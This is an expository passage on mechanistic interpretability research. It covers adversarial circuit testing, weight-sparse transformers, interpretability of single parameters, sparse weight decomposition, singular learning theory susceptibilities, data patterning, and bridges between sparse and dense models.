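In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues ran two searches for the parts behind this prediction. In one, they required only that the kept parts produce "her" by themselves, and they found six. These form two paths, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that starts from the verb "lost". With only these six parts kept, the probability rose to 0.895.

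But when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Many of the extra parts probably suppress words that the model would otherwise predict.

This matters for much of the work on circuits, which usually tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it at once. This can show that a few components are enough to produce an answer, but the intact model may rely on many others. If the circuit gives the answer a higher probability than the full model does, that is a warning sign, because the circuit is not reproducing the behavior it is meant to explain.

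### Attention across heads, and an edit by hand

An attention head compares a query computed at the current position with keys computed at earlier ones. In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part are each needed at more than 96% of tokens, and together they make heads attend to recent tokens. One head does this most strongly, so a researcher studying heads would probably call it the previous-token head. But removing the interaction between these two parts also removed attention to recent tokens in other heads. Most query and key parts in this layer have weights in several heads, so a single head may be the wrong unit for describing attention.

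Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a part that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its write direction to point toward the token "o", so that the model would complete a colon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

They compared the edit with LoRA, which trains a small correction to a weight matrix. A correction trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby tokens but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both measures. The edit shows that a part's description can guide a change to the weights, but the researchers say they picked a favourable case, and the comparison gives little reason to prefer editing this way when training examples are available.

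### Training a network to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to divide up. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which discourages a network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

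They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicted code equally well.

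The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of these connections serve other purposes.

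Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer context. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens would exceed it, at 0.2, but two among 40 would fall short, at 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment made it treat flat lists as nested. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers made them for new inputs and checked them on the whole model.

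The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the researchers couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because those circuits seemed simple. Circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons with several roles.

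Their search replaces everything outside the circuit at once, like the search that found six parts for "her". Removing the circuit severely harms performance, which shows that the model needs it, but other parts may also contribute. Gao and colleagues agree that a stricter test is necessary.

### Can single weights be described?

If a network has few connections, each one may have a recognisable role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by setting one MLP weight at a time to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the rules on new text.

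Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. A rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of all positions, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

Their strictest measure counts a weight only if it has a rule that holds up across ten further samples of text. By this measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a rule. In another pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% did in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model, 0.4% did. One rule covers verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

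Weights in the dense models mostly have smaller effects, which makes rules harder to verify. But the sparse models still scored higher when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Even in the best model, most weights had no reliable short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Sparse factors for an ordinary model

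Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model by a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. This adds a set of new units between A and B, each of which reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. They choose A and B to reproduce W's outputs on a small sample of text.

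For single matrices, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, this method matched the accuracy of trained replacements such as transcoders with less than 1% of their data. Circuits built from the new units also needed fewer connections, but the saving in data is more impressive because the method was designed to have few connections. With its original loss, VPD never matched the original model closely enough for Yan and colleagues to compare its circuits. This is weak evidence against VPD because it has many settings to tune.

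Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero entries further, which lowered the loss to 3.44. That is about the same as a model trained to be sparse from the start (3.45), and it took less than 1% of the training text. But this extra training rewarded predicting text rather than matching GPT-2, so the result may be a good sparse language model without faithfully representing GPT-2.

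Sparse factors also depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. If the stream were rotated, units that wrote to a few coordinates would write to many, whereas VPD's parts would rotate with the matrix. Training a network with sparse weights avoids this problem because the constraint makes the choice of axes matter from the start.

### Reading structure from the loss

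Researchers use singular learning theory to find structure in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. Halving ε divides the volume of this region by 2^λ, where λ is the solution's local learning coefficient.

With two weights a and b and a loss of a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc. Halving ε halves its area, so λ = 1. In a deep linear network with loss (s − ab)², raising a and lowering b can leave the product unchanged. The region is a thin band along the curve ab = s, and halving ε divides its width by only √2, so λ = ½. A lower λ means the weights can vary more while the loss stays low.

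When two solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian inference favours the one with more slack. With n training examples, the odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the difference in λ, so a difference of ½ and 10,000 examples give odds of about 100 to 1. Applying this to neural networks assumes that gradient descent tends to find the same solutions. There is some evidence for this assumption but no general proof.

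Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, relate the training data to how much one component's weights can vary without raising the loss much. Researchers sample many slightly altered versions of an attention head's weights, holding the rest of the network fixed, and record how the loss changes. The head's susceptibility to a token in its context is the rate at which this loss change would itself vary if that example became more common in the training data. Researchers can estimate it without retraining, from the covariance between the loss on that token and the average loss across the samples.

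The method doesn't assume that features are directions or that few are active at once, although researchers still choose which components to vary. Its results partly agree with those of sparse autoencoders. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites work in which half the groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M matched autoencoder features from the larger Pythia-70M.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

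Wang and Murfet use the same measurements in reverse. If the matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ dh. To produce a chosen change in structure, they solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest suitable change. They call this patterning.

Their first test used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, in which one of the main patterns in χ links repeated text to the induction heads. They trained new models, changing how much the tokens identified by this pattern counted toward the loss. When those tokens counted for almost nothing, induction heads did not form. When they counted four times as much as normal, the heads formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of one or two. The direction of this result is predictable from what induction heads do, so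 the test is mainly a check that the method works.

In the second test, transformers were trained to recognise correctly nested brackets, but two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. The data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could either check the nesting or just compare the two counts. Comparing counts is only the first of the two checks in the C-RASP program for balanced brackets. Testing a model on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, since only the nesting check rejects them. On average, 100 models trained on the original data rejected 31% of them.

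Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make models favour one solution over the other. They added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding these strings raised λ for the nesting solution. All 100 new models trained with them learned to compare counts, and average accuracy on the missing strings fell to 0.4%. Both rules classify the added strings the same way, so the new data didn't directly teach the models which rule to use.

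Another set of strings was meant to raise λ for the counting solution. Average accuracy did rise, to 49.7%, but λ fell for both solutions, and more for nesting, so the intervention worked for a different reason from the one predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of very small changes. Controlling which algorithm a model learns is a demanding test of understanding, and these results support the theory only in part.

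### What sparse models can tell us about ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share recurring circuit patterns. This has some support, since long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But attention computes weighted averages in every transformer, so a dense model could make these errors even if the rest of its circuit were different. Making a model sparse might change its algorithm. Changing how much ordinary attention a network used was enough to switch it between the clock and pizza algorithms, and setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero is a much larger change.

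Bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it, test the connection more directly. They let a computation start in one model and continue in the other. In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar test with a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

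The dense model therefore uses information that corresponds to the sparse model's signals, but it may compute it through many more connections. The sparse model also learned to match this dense model, so a sparse model trained separately might not use the same signals. Because the method takes a lot of compute, Gao and colleagues suggest building bridges to frontier models only for narrow sets of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.
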